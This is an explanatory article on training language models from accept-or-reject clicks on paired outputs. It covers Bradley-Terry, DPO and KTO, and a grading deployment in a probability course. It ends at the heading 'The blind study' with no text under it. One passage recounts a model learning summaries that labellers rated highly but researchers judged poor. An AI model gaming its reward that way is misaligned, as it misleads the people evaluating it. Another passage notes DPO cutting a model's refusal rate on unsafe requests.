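# Collecting preference data by accepting or rejecting paired model outputs

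## What is an accept-or-reject preference loop, and what work is it meant to save?

An accept-or-reject loop is a system that shows people an AI model's outputs, records which ones they accept, and trains the model on that record before the next round. Developers have put such loops into grading software and code editors, where people have to look at model outputs anyway. If the record is good enough to train on, ordinary work can supply some of the human judgements that AI companies otherwise pay for separately.

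Suppose a teaching assistant is grading homework in a university probability course. Next to a student's answer, the screen shows two drafted comments. The assistant reads both and clicks the better one. The student receives that comment, and the system records which draft was chosen and which was rejected. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech, in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, describe a system of this kind, which they ran in two offerings of one course. It handled only comments, not grades. After each assignment, they trained the model on the assistants' choices, and the updated model drafted comments for the next assignment.

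Each draft is a candidate, and the click produces a preference pair, consisting of a prompt (here the question and the student's answer) and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The person who chooses, here a grader, is called an annotator. Training on these pairs is a form of fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned language in general. The older method of fine-tuning on preferences uses a reward model, a second model that predicts with a single number how much a person would like a response. Developers then adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, a kind of automated trial and error, until its outputs receive high predicted rewards. Woodrow and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

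Some researchers call this sort of arrangement human-AI teaming. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026), a trial of a similar tool called FeedbackWriter, uses the term for teaching assistants who work from AI suggestions. The term is loose: Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, define it broadly as humans and AI systems working interdependently towards a shared goal, and sort 53 experimental papers into five quite different types of team. A team usually differs from a person using a tool in that, among other things, its members depend on each other and it lasts beyond one interaction. The grading loop arguably meets both criteria, since the assistant's click depends on the drafts and next week's drafts depend on the click. But it would meet them even if the assistant's clicks were poor judgments of the drafts.

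### Conventional labelling

In conventional labelling, paid annotators compare outputs under written guidelines, as a task separate from other work. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), from OpenAI, is an early and unusually well-documented example. The researchers wanted a model that writes good short summaries of Reddit posts. Because there is no formula for a good summary, they asked people to compare summaries two at a time.

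The researchers put a lot of work into collecting these comparisons. New labellers practised on a shared set of posts, sometimes with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had picked and why, and the researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller read them without the original post and wrote down what they seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a common pool so that the researchers could measure agreement. About 80 contractors worked on the project for an hourly wage, according to OpenAI's plain-language account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*.

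The resulting dataset contained 64,832 comparisons and took thousands of labeller hours. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to tune a summarizer. People preferred the tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

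Stiennon and colleagues already worked in rounds, sending out a batch of comparisons, retraining on everything collected so far, and sampling new summaries from the improved models. They trace their reward model back to earlier research on search engines, some of which learned to rank results from the links users clicked.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Annotators can choose between two responses instead of giving each a mark out of five. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between pairs of one- to two-second video clips. They chose comparisons mainly because people found it far easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

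Much of the trouble with scores is that people use the scale differently. An annotator who adds a point to everything will give different scores from a stricter colleague, but the two can still agree on which output is better, because the extra point raises both outputs equally. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgement, reports that annotators' average scores on a five-point scale ran from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores at either extreme ran from 10% to 81%. Rankings built from pairwise choices stayed closer to the group's consensus than rankings built from scores.

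In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight people judge image captions by rating them and by comparing them directly. Raters agreed on 85% of the comparisons implied by their ratings, 95% of direct comparisons between captioned images, and 90% of direct comparisons between two captions for the same image. I would not rely heavily on the 95% figure.

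The pairs behind it differed by an average of 2.57 points on a five-point scale, so most choices were easy. Each task also had only ten items, and the items differed between tasks. The 90% figure comes from closer pairs and is the better guide.

Comparing two answers is also easier than writing one. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training models from human feedback, treats this as the basis of the whole practice, since people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, says comparing is sometimes easier than the alternatives but still takes "a lot of direct concerted effort", which leaves human feedback scarce.

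### From choices to scores: the Bradley-Terry model

A pile of choices becomes useful for training once some rule connects them to an underlying quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

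where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives A about 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Only the gap matters: add ten to every score and no prediction changes.

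To train a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues minimized the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all their comparisons. This penalty is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen summary two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen summary two points below. Training shifts the scores to reduce the penalty.

The formula also gives a rough sense of how noisy even careful labels are. Labellers in the summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time. If every pair had the same gap in score and people chose independently, each labeller would have picked the higher-scoring summary about 83% of the time. Some of their choices of the lower-scoring summary would be label noise, meaning recorded preferences that differ from what the person would choose on careful reflection. Others would be differences of taste, and the formula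 can't separate the two.

Bradley-Terry also assumes that a person's chance of error approaches zero as the gap between the two outputs' scores grows. People don't behave this way, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, however obvious the choice. The model also rules out circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Lambert objects that real preferences can be circular, that they drift and depend on framing, and that one number has to represent accuracy, tone, length and everything else.

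### Four ways to ask

What a click can express depends on the options around it.

Under a forced choice, the annotator must pick one of two candidates and cannot reject both. A graded scale also lets them record how strongly they prefer their choice. Lambert cites an eight-point scale with no midpoint from Anthropic's early Claude models. In either case, the record doesn't show whether the chosen response was excellent or merely less wrong than the other. Many labelling projects loosen the rule for this reason. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equal, which counted as half a vote for each, or as impossible to compare, in which case the pair was dropped.

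Other interfaces let the person accept one candidate or ignore both. *Copilot Arena* (2025) describes an extension that shows programmers paired code completions in their editor while they work. Accepting one suggests that it is better than the other and also good enough to use, while a forced choice can suggest only the first. Ignoring both is much harder to interpret, because both may have been wrong, or the programmer may have already known what to type and never looked.

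Many products show only a single suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, of the code editor company Cursor, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next action and displays the prediction when it is confident enough. The programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, but each acceptance compares the suggestion only with whatever the programmer had in mind, not with a second output, so it yields no preference pair. Cursor uses this feedback for reinforcement learning instead. Rejections are even harder to interpret. In the setup that RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents, a coding plugin reports a rejection whenever the user makes some other edit or fails to press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user has only stepped away from the computer.

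The grading system of Woodrow and colleagues offers the widest range of options, letting assistants choose a draft, edit it, or write a new comment. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) calls an edit corrective feedback, which is an improved version of something the person was shown. An edit shows where the draft fell short. A comment written from scratch is demonstrative feedback, an example of what the person wants that does not depend on any draft. Writing one suggests that neither draft was good enough, although some assistants may just prefer their own voice. FeedbackWriter's default is to adopt no suggestion unless the assistant selects it, so accepting one takes a deliberate act.

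### What the click does for the person who makes it

Conventional labelling often shows two outputs side by side too, so this layout does not distinguish accept-or-reject loops. In Cohere's evaluation of its language model, described in *Command A* (2025), annotators saw one prompt and two completions in shuffled order, rated each completion from 1 to 5, and then chose among five options from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle.

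Woodrow and colleagues collected preferences in both ways in one project. Ten current or former course staff compared pairs of comments in a blind study, and teaching assistants chose between comments while they graded. The main difference is that the graders' choices did useful work as well as producing data, because each chosen comment went to a student and saved the grader from writing one. A grader's choice therefore reflects what they are willing to send, by their own standards and under whatever time pressure the job brings. Lambert lists it as an open question whether labels from a workplace carry over to end users at all.

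The loop is meant to reduce the oversight burden, which is the time and attention people spend reading candidate outputs, deciding between them, writing or correcting text, and later checking what was sent out.

Accepting a candidate with a click most clearly saves the person from writing a response, which can be the hardest part of the work. Assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial, for example, struggled to write comments that helped a student without giving away the solution. But the click only saves this work when a candidate is acceptable, so the saving depends on the acceptance rate, the share of items on which the person accepts a candidate instead of writing a response or moving on.

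Raters have more to read, because there are two drafts where there might have been one or none. Minni and colleagues estimate that comparing captions roughly doubles the reading. Their raters still took slightly less time per comparison (about 9.5 seconds) than per mark (10.2 seconds), but captions are short. Christiano and colleagues found that, beyond very short clips, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The time needed to compare two long comments or two blocks of code would presumably grow in a similar way.

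The person still has to decide which output is better, and the click only records that decision. Deciding may even get harder as the model improves and both candidates become decent. In the summarization project, agreement between labellers and researchers was about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons and about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest.

It is less clear that the loop saves the work of checking. Woodrow and colleagues require a person to review every AI-generated comment before a student sees it, but in a busy grading session that review may consist only of the click. The click can replace a later check only if the person checked before clicking. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), a study of another tool that drafts feedback, teaching assistants warned that graders might defer to the drafts without enough verification, and the designers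 responded by showing drafts only after grading was finished.

Clicking accept or reject takes little effort, which is also the main reason to distrust the resulting labels. OpenAI's labelling included slow steps to make people judge carefully, such as practice rounds and reading the summaries without the post, and a loop built into daily work drops most of them. In the loop's favour, a grader who must answer to a student has a stake in the choice that an hourly contractor lacks. But in an earlier OpenAI project, the labellers' idea of quality differed from the researchers', and the model learned to write summaries that the labellers rated highly and the researchers thought fairly poor. A loop that trains on hurried clicks could fail the same way, and the failure would be harder to notice unless a second person checked the clicks.

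## How does a click become a training pair, and what does DPO learn from it?

Before clicks can be used for training, a program has to turn each log entry into preference pairs. DPO then adjusts the model to fit those pairs. Both steps lose some of what the person meant by clicking.

### From log entry to preference pair

When a teaching assistant sends a candidate verbatim, Woodrow and colleagues create one pair, with that candidate as the chosen response and the other as the rejected one. When the assistant edits a candidate or writes a new comment, the assistant's text becomes the chosen response in two pairs, one against each original candidate. Each pair also includes a prompt with the instructions, the question, a sample solution and the student's work.

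The invented log below covers ten student answers, each with candidates A and B.

| Entry | What the grader did | Pairs for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sent A | A over B |
| 2 | Sent B | B over A |
| 3 | Sent A | A over B |
| 4 | Edited A and sent the result | Edit over A; edit over B |
| 5 | Wrote a new comment | New comment over A; new comment over B |
| 6 | Sent A | A over B |
| 7 | Marked both as unsuitable, wrote nothing | None |
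| 8 | Wrote a new comment | New comment over A; new comment over B |
| 9 | Sent B | B over A |
| 10 | Edited B and sent the result | Edit over A; edit over B |

The ten entries give 13 pairs: five from the verbatim choices, four from the edits and four from the new comments. The acceptance rate is 50%, or 70% if edits count as acceptances. In eight of the pairs, which come from only four entries, the chosen comment is one the grader wrote or edited. In the real deployment, assistants wrote their own comments for roughly half to 71% of answers, depending on the assignment, so under this rule roughly two thirds to five sixths of the pairs would train the model to prefer a human comment.

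A grader who edits A presumably thought it was better than B, but the rule creates no pair to record this. It also gives a one-word correction the same weight as a complete rewrite.

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that an edit is a particularly dependable kind of preference. An editor deliberately turns one text into a better one, so the edit itself shows which version they prefer, whereas someone comparing two finished texts has to work out which is better. Their field is machine translation, where earlier research had found pairwise choices less reliable than five-point ratings, the reverse of the usual pattern. They point out that two plausible translations can differ in fluency, faithfulness and terminology all at once.

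In their setup, a draft that the editor leaves unchanged produces no preference, because the "edited" and original texts are the same. This was true of 448 of their 7,000 German training examples and 5,263 of their 9,290 Russian ones. The grading loop can form a pair from an unchanged draft only because it also shows a second draft.

Entry 7 yields no training pairs for a similar reason. DPO needs a better and a worse response to the same prompt, and a grader who rejects both candidates hasn't supplied a better one. The entry becomes two pairs if the grader then writes a comment. Otherwise, DPO can't use the rejections, even though they record a clear judgement.

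### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the goal that developers already pursued with a reward model and reinforcement learning. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model writes $y$. The goal is to find the model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

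Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a fixed copy usually made just before this training began. The KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Without this penalty, the model could drift into strange text that a reward model overrates, or collapse into giving one high-scoring answer every time.

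Mathematicians already knew the solution to this problem:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and rescale so that everything adds up to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to compute. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by turning the equation inside out and solving for the reward:

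$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so when both responses answer the same prompt, the term cancels. This leaves a formula for the probability of each recorded choice that contains no reward model, and DPO trains the language model to make those choices as probable as possible. The formula is shortest in terms of a response's log-ratio, which measures how much more or less likely the response has become since training began:

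$$\rho(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\right]$$

Training minimizes this quantity, so without the leading minus sign it would make the recorded choices as improbable as possible. Woodrow and colleagues omit the sign from their printed formula, presumably by mistake, since they trained with a standard tool, Hugging Face's DPOTrainer, which supplies its own loss.

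Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, and that partway through training the chosen comment has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected comment has a log-ratio of −1. The chosen comment is then about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected comment about 0.37 times as likely. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$. The logistic function turns 0.3 into 0.574, so the model implies a 57% chance that a person would make the recorded choice. The loss is $-\log 0.574$, or about 0.554. It was 0.693 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero, so the model has made modest progress.

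If the grader had clicked the wrong draft, the chosen and rejected comments would be swapped. The margin would be −0.3 and the loss about 0.854.

When $\beta$ is small, the two log-ratios have to differ by a lot before the loss gets really low. To reach a margin of 2, and a loss of about 0.13, they have to differ by 20. That difference is spread over many tokens. If both comments are 100 tokens long, it only requires each token of the chosen one to become about 10% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 10% less likely.

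### How hard each pair pushes

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters alters the loss fastest. For one pair, the DPO gradient is

$$-\beta\, \sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)\left[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Training steps against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down. The factor in front sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, and 0.426 in the example above because the model already ranks the pair correctly. As the margin widens it shrinks towards zero, so DPO spends little effort on choices that the model already predicts. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

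With the label flipped, the factor is 0.574. A mistaken click therefore pushes the model about a third harder than the correct click would have, because the training program treats a mistake the same way as a preference the model hasn't learned yet.

### Both responses can become less likely

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. The loss falls if the chosen response's log-ratio rises and the rejected response's drops, but it also falls if both drop and the rejected response's drops more.

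Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, and they produced it with just one prompt and two one-word answers. When they trained the model Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to as low as 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. In another test, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In their explanation, the update follows the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers. If the answers are alike, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder can point toward some other answer.

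The damage also occurs outside toy prompts. Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train a chat model to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses largely fixed the problem. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the problem to pairs with similar responses, and proposes reducing the weight on the rejected response. The problem is still open, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) is a recent attempt to work out what kind of loss would avoid it.

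This is awkward for the conversion rule, because a lightly edited draft and its original are about as similar as two responses get. But the advantage of such a pair is that the editor wanted nearly every difference in it.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo make small improvements to drafts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then trained Llama to prefer the improved versions. With a modified loss that explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, these pairs gave the best result in the study, a gain of 7.65 points on a benchmark of hard questions. With ordinary DPO, the same pairs gained only 0.55 points at best. On a later version of the benchmark, the gains were 5.05 points with DPO and 5.95 with the modified loss, so it is uncertain how much worse DPO is for such pairs.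 Still, anyone collecting many small edits has reason to try something other than plain DPO.

Another option is to narrow the pair to the edit itself. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes a DPO variant in which everything before the error joins the prompt, the editor's replacement is the chosen response, and the model's original words are the rejected one. Identical opening text already cancels in the ordinary DPO loss, so the variant differs mainly in ignoring whatever follows the edit. The paper offers this as an alternative to its own method but does not compare the two.

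### Clicks that come without a pair

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) can use the entries that DPO has to drop, because it needs single responses, each labeled desirable or undesirable. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues named the method after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

For a desirable response with log-ratio $\rho$, the loss is $\lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(\rho - z_0))]$, and for an undesirable one it is $\lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \rho))]$. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of example counts. The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference model. In practice, the training program computes it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, averaging their log-ratios,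 and replacing a negative average with zero. A desirable response's log-ratio has to rise more than this general drift to reduce its loss, so the model makes no progress by raising all log-ratios together.

With $z_0 = 0.5$ and both weights at 1, the desirable and undesirable comments in the earlier example both have a loss of about 0.463, because each is 1.5 away from the reference point on the correct side.

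Under KTO, the invented log gives nine desirable texts and 15 undesirable ones, counting each text once. Entry 7 now contributes two undesirable drafts. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise setting the weights so that the total weight of the desirable examples is 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. With $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ would be between about 1.7 and 2.5.

The KTO paper calls it naive to treat every losing response as undesirable, and in a grading loop it plainly is, because a grader who sends A may have thought B was fine too. KTO is a more natural fit for products that show one suggestion at a time, like the code editors described earlier, because an accepted suggestion can count as desirable without a second output. Rejections in those products are ambiguous, so they would still make poor labels.

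KTO apparently loses little by giving up the comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a public preference dataset, using either DPO on the full pairs or KTO on one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the KTO model beat the dataset's preferred answers 63% of the time and the DPO model 60%. The error margins of almost four points overlap, so this is better evidence that KTO matches DPO than that it beats it. In another test, on Llama-7B, KTO still did at least as well as DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples.

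KTO also differs from DPO when a label conflicts very strongly with what the model already predicts. The example's influence fades towards zero in KTO but grows towards the maximum in DPO. This helps protect KTO against mistaken clicks, but it may also ignore hard examples that were labelled correctly.

### Where the candidates come from

Rafailov and colleagues intended both candidates to be samples from the reference model, with a person choosing between them. Candidates are on-policy when the model being trained generated them, and off-policy when they come from other models or an existing dataset. A click on an on-policy pair gives feedback on text the model actually produces. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) is an early argument for using such pairs.

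Later results are more mixed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models on each kind of data and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with reference answers and corrects for length. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from on-policy pairs and 3.1 from off-policy ones. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 5.6 from on-policy pairs and 12.7 from off-policy ones. After training on off-policy pairs, Zephyr gained a further 12.5 points from on-policy pairs but only 3.0 from more off-policy pairs. The smallest model, Phi-2, got slightly worse with on-policy data.

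Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples from outside sources and, once it is reasonably good, benefits from judgements of its own output. An AI model supplied all their preference labels, so the experiment isolates the effect of the text's source but doesn't show how people would have chosen. Their finding suggests starting a new accept-or-reject loop with existing human text. Woodrow and colleagues did roughly this, training their first model on comments that assistants had written in earlier terms and beginning preference training after the first assignment.

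Their loop was only half on-policy, however, because one draft came from the model in training, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the other came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used GPT-4o because the course staff already thought its comments were strong, and because each click then also gave a rough comparison of the two models. Each round of retraining used an average of 1,408 examples and took about seven hours on three GPUs.

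Drafts from two different models differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the grader's choice. If graders prefer GPT-4o's drafts because they are more accurate, training may also teach the model GPT-4o's length, tone or formatting. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested an extreme case, with GPT-4 Turbo writing every chosen response and Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing every rejected one. DPO on those pairs lowered Llama's score by five points even at the best moment in training, while on-policy pairs for the same prompts raised it by four points at best. The grading loop is less extreme because graders sometimes prefer Llama's draft, but the risk grows when one model wins most of the time.

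A pair can also compare a person's text with a model's. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) show in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that if the chosen responses stay fixed while the current model keeps generating the rejected ones, DPO becomes almost the same as supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the chosen text. To check this, they ran both methods on the same chosen responses and got similar AlpacaEval scores, with 37.6 for DPO and 35.8 for imitation on one dataset, and 19.0 and 18.7 on another. Their proof assumes a small $\beta$ and chosen responses that are independent of the rejected ones. A comment that a grader wrote from scratch might meet the independence assumption, but an edited draft would not, because it is based on the rejected text. For comments written from scratch, the rejected drafts may therefore add little beyond what imitation would teach.

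Imitation may even be the better first step. Berger and colleagues trained a translation model on edited translations, using a method closely related to DPO. On English to Russian, where the original model often translated its instructions instead of the source text, preference training alone raised an automatic quality score from 65 to 73. Imitating the edited translations raised it to 94, and imitation followed by preference training raised it to about 95. Preference training raises the better response's probability relative to the worse one's, so if both start out very unlikely, the better one can stay too unlikely to appear.

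### Why near-identical candidates teach little

Two samples from one model often say much the same thing. If they are word-for-word identical, the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel and the click has no effect. Pan and colleagues derive a more general version. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ describe how often each response turns up as chosen and as rejected, and the two are independent, DPO's ideal end point is

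$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

When people choose and reject the same kinds of response equally often, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the formula returns the reference model, so training on their clicks has no effect.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took a model that wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it with DPO on pairs in which they controlled the number of headings. When both responses had three headings, the trained model wrote 6.1 per answer. When the chosen response had three and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading.

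So the two responses in a useful pair should differ in a way that matters and as little as possible in other ways. *DCRM* (2025) measures this with a score that is high when the chosen response has a much higher reward than the rejected one but the two are close in wording and probability.

### How good does the chosen response have to be?

Pan and colleagues tried to separate the quality of the chosen response from the size of the gap between it and the rejected one. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and took 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, both public datasets. They collected five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them from best to worst. They then built pairs by holding one response fixed and varying the other, and averaged the results over three training runs.

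The AlpacaEval scores below are for UltraFeedback. The untrained model scored 12.7.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |

Changing the rejected response moves the score by about three points, while changing the chosen one moves it by almost eleven. On Open Assistant 2, the ranges are narrower, at less than two points for the rejected response and almost six for the chosen one.

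In a further experiment, they changed only the gap and kept the chosen responses identical, which made a difference of 0.8 to 1.4 points. Raising the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same gained 7.1 to 8.7 points. They also found that making 10% of the data on-policy added about five points when the chosen responses were good and about two when they were poor.

These results are strongest on AlpacaEval, which rewards general helpfulness and style. On tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the differences are often a point or two and not always in the same direction. A reward model did all the ranking, so "best" means best by that model's standards. But the main asymmetry is large, and the formula above gives a reason for it. The chosen responses determine where the probability goes, while many different sets of rejected responses can produce nearly the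 same ratio.

### The less bad of two poor drafts

Suppose both drafts misread a student's proof, but one is more polite. A grader who is forced to choose clicks the more polite one, and DPO receives a pair with the same form as one from a choice between two excellent comments.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that such clicks are much less useful than clicks on good drafts, though not necessarily worthless. Even the "low over worst" pairs roughly doubled the AlpacaEval score on UltraFeedback, but on Open Assistant 2 the same kind of pair cut an instruction-following score from 74.3 to 66.5.

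Geng and colleagues are more optimistic. They started from the same model as Pan and colleagues and trained it to prefer the answers of a model with 3 billion parameters to those of one with 1.5 billion. The model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with pairs from much stronger models. Even when the chosen answers came from a model that scored more than 11 points below the one being trained, there was a gain of 2.1 points. Training on weak answers by imitation made the model worse in their tests, so the benefit came from the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers.

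The two studies disagree less than it first appears. Geng and colleagues also found that very weak chosen answers helped less, and that the benefit of better ones levelled off once they were about as good as the trained model's own. Drafts from the current model meet that standard on average, almost by definition. Geng and colleagues' gains also depend on a consistent difference across thousands of pairs. Consistently choosing the less wrong draft could teach a model to be less wrong, but in the example of the misread proof the drafts differ in politeness, so the click would teach politeness.

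A click also can't supply the correct reading of the proof if neither draft contains it. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged when that response never appears among the candidates. This result can't hold exactly for a real neural network, because one update changes the probabilities of many responses, as the rise in the probability of "Yes" in Razin and colleagues' experiment shows. But any increase in the missing response's probability would be a side effect of training on other responses. A grader who writes the right comment adds it directly to the data, and under Woodrow and colleagues' rule it counts twice.

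When the grader has no time to write, it would help to record that the winning draft was poor. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues offer a loss for such pairs that lowers the probability of both responses, and lowers that of the rejected one more. On a dataset where weaker models had written most of the winning answers, its best gain was 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 for DPO. They suggest scoring the responses with a reward model and using the scores to choose a loss for each pair. In an accept-or-reject loop, a second button for "better, but not good enough" could provide the same information.

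## What happened when such loops were put into daily work?

When Woodrow and colleagues used their grading loop in a real course, the teaching assistants wrote their own comments more often than they accepted a model's draft in all but one of the rounds with usable figures. Each assignment was one round, and every student answer came with two drafts, one from Llama and one from GPT-4o. The first offering of the course had two rounds, with 330 students and 15 assistants, and the second had three, with 289 students and 13 assistants.

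| Round | Offering | Assistant's own comment | Llama draft | GPT-4o draft | Llama's share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 71.2% | 12.5% | 16.3% | 43% |
| 2 | First | 49.2% | 29.7% | 21.1% | 58% |
| 3 | Second | 68.9% | 16.3% | 14.8% | 52% |
| 5 | Second | 58.7% | 27.5% | 13.8% | 67% |

Round 4 is missing for two reasons. A formatting bug hid the equations in students' explanations from both models, which is a serious problem in a probability course. The round also produced preference data for only two problems instead of the usual three or four.

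The acceptance rate rose from 29% to 51% in the first offering and from 31% to 41% in the second. Training may not explain these increases, because the model was trained again between rounds 2 and 3 and the acceptance rate fell by 20 points. No problem appeared twice, so some assignments may have suited the models better. Each problem also had a single grader. If that means one assistant commented on every student's answer to a problem, each row of the table reflects the habits of two to four people, and one assistant who never used drafts could shift a row by 25 points or more.

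The last column is more reliable, because each grader compared two drafts responding to the same answer. Llama lost to GPT-4o in round 1, before any preference training, but by round 5 assistants picked Llama's draft twice as often as GPT-4o's. That is an achievement for a model with 8 billion parameters, though it rests on a handful of graders, and Woodrow and colleagues call the comparison noisy.

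### What the model trained on

At round 5's shares, 1,000 student answers would produce 413 accepted drafts and 587 assistant-written comments. Under the conversion rule described earlier, each accepted draft gives one pair and each assistant-written comment gives two, for a total of 1,587 pairs. The chosen comment would be human-written in 74% of them.

The calculation assumes that every edited draft counts as an assistant's own comment, but Woodrow and colleagues don't specify this. If some edits were counted in the Llama and GPT-4o columns instead, those answers would yield two pairs rather than one, and both figures would rise. The estimate still looks about right, since it gives 1,376 pairs for 289 students answering three problems, and the actual datasets averaged 1,408 examples.

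Only about a quarter of the pairs came from assistants clicking to choose between two drafts. The rest came from assistants doing the writing that the drafts were supposed to save them, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that these pairs may have taught the model little beyond imitation. We can't separate the effect of the clicks from that of imitation, because Woodrow and colleagues did not train a comparison model to imitate the same comments without the clicks.

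### The blind study

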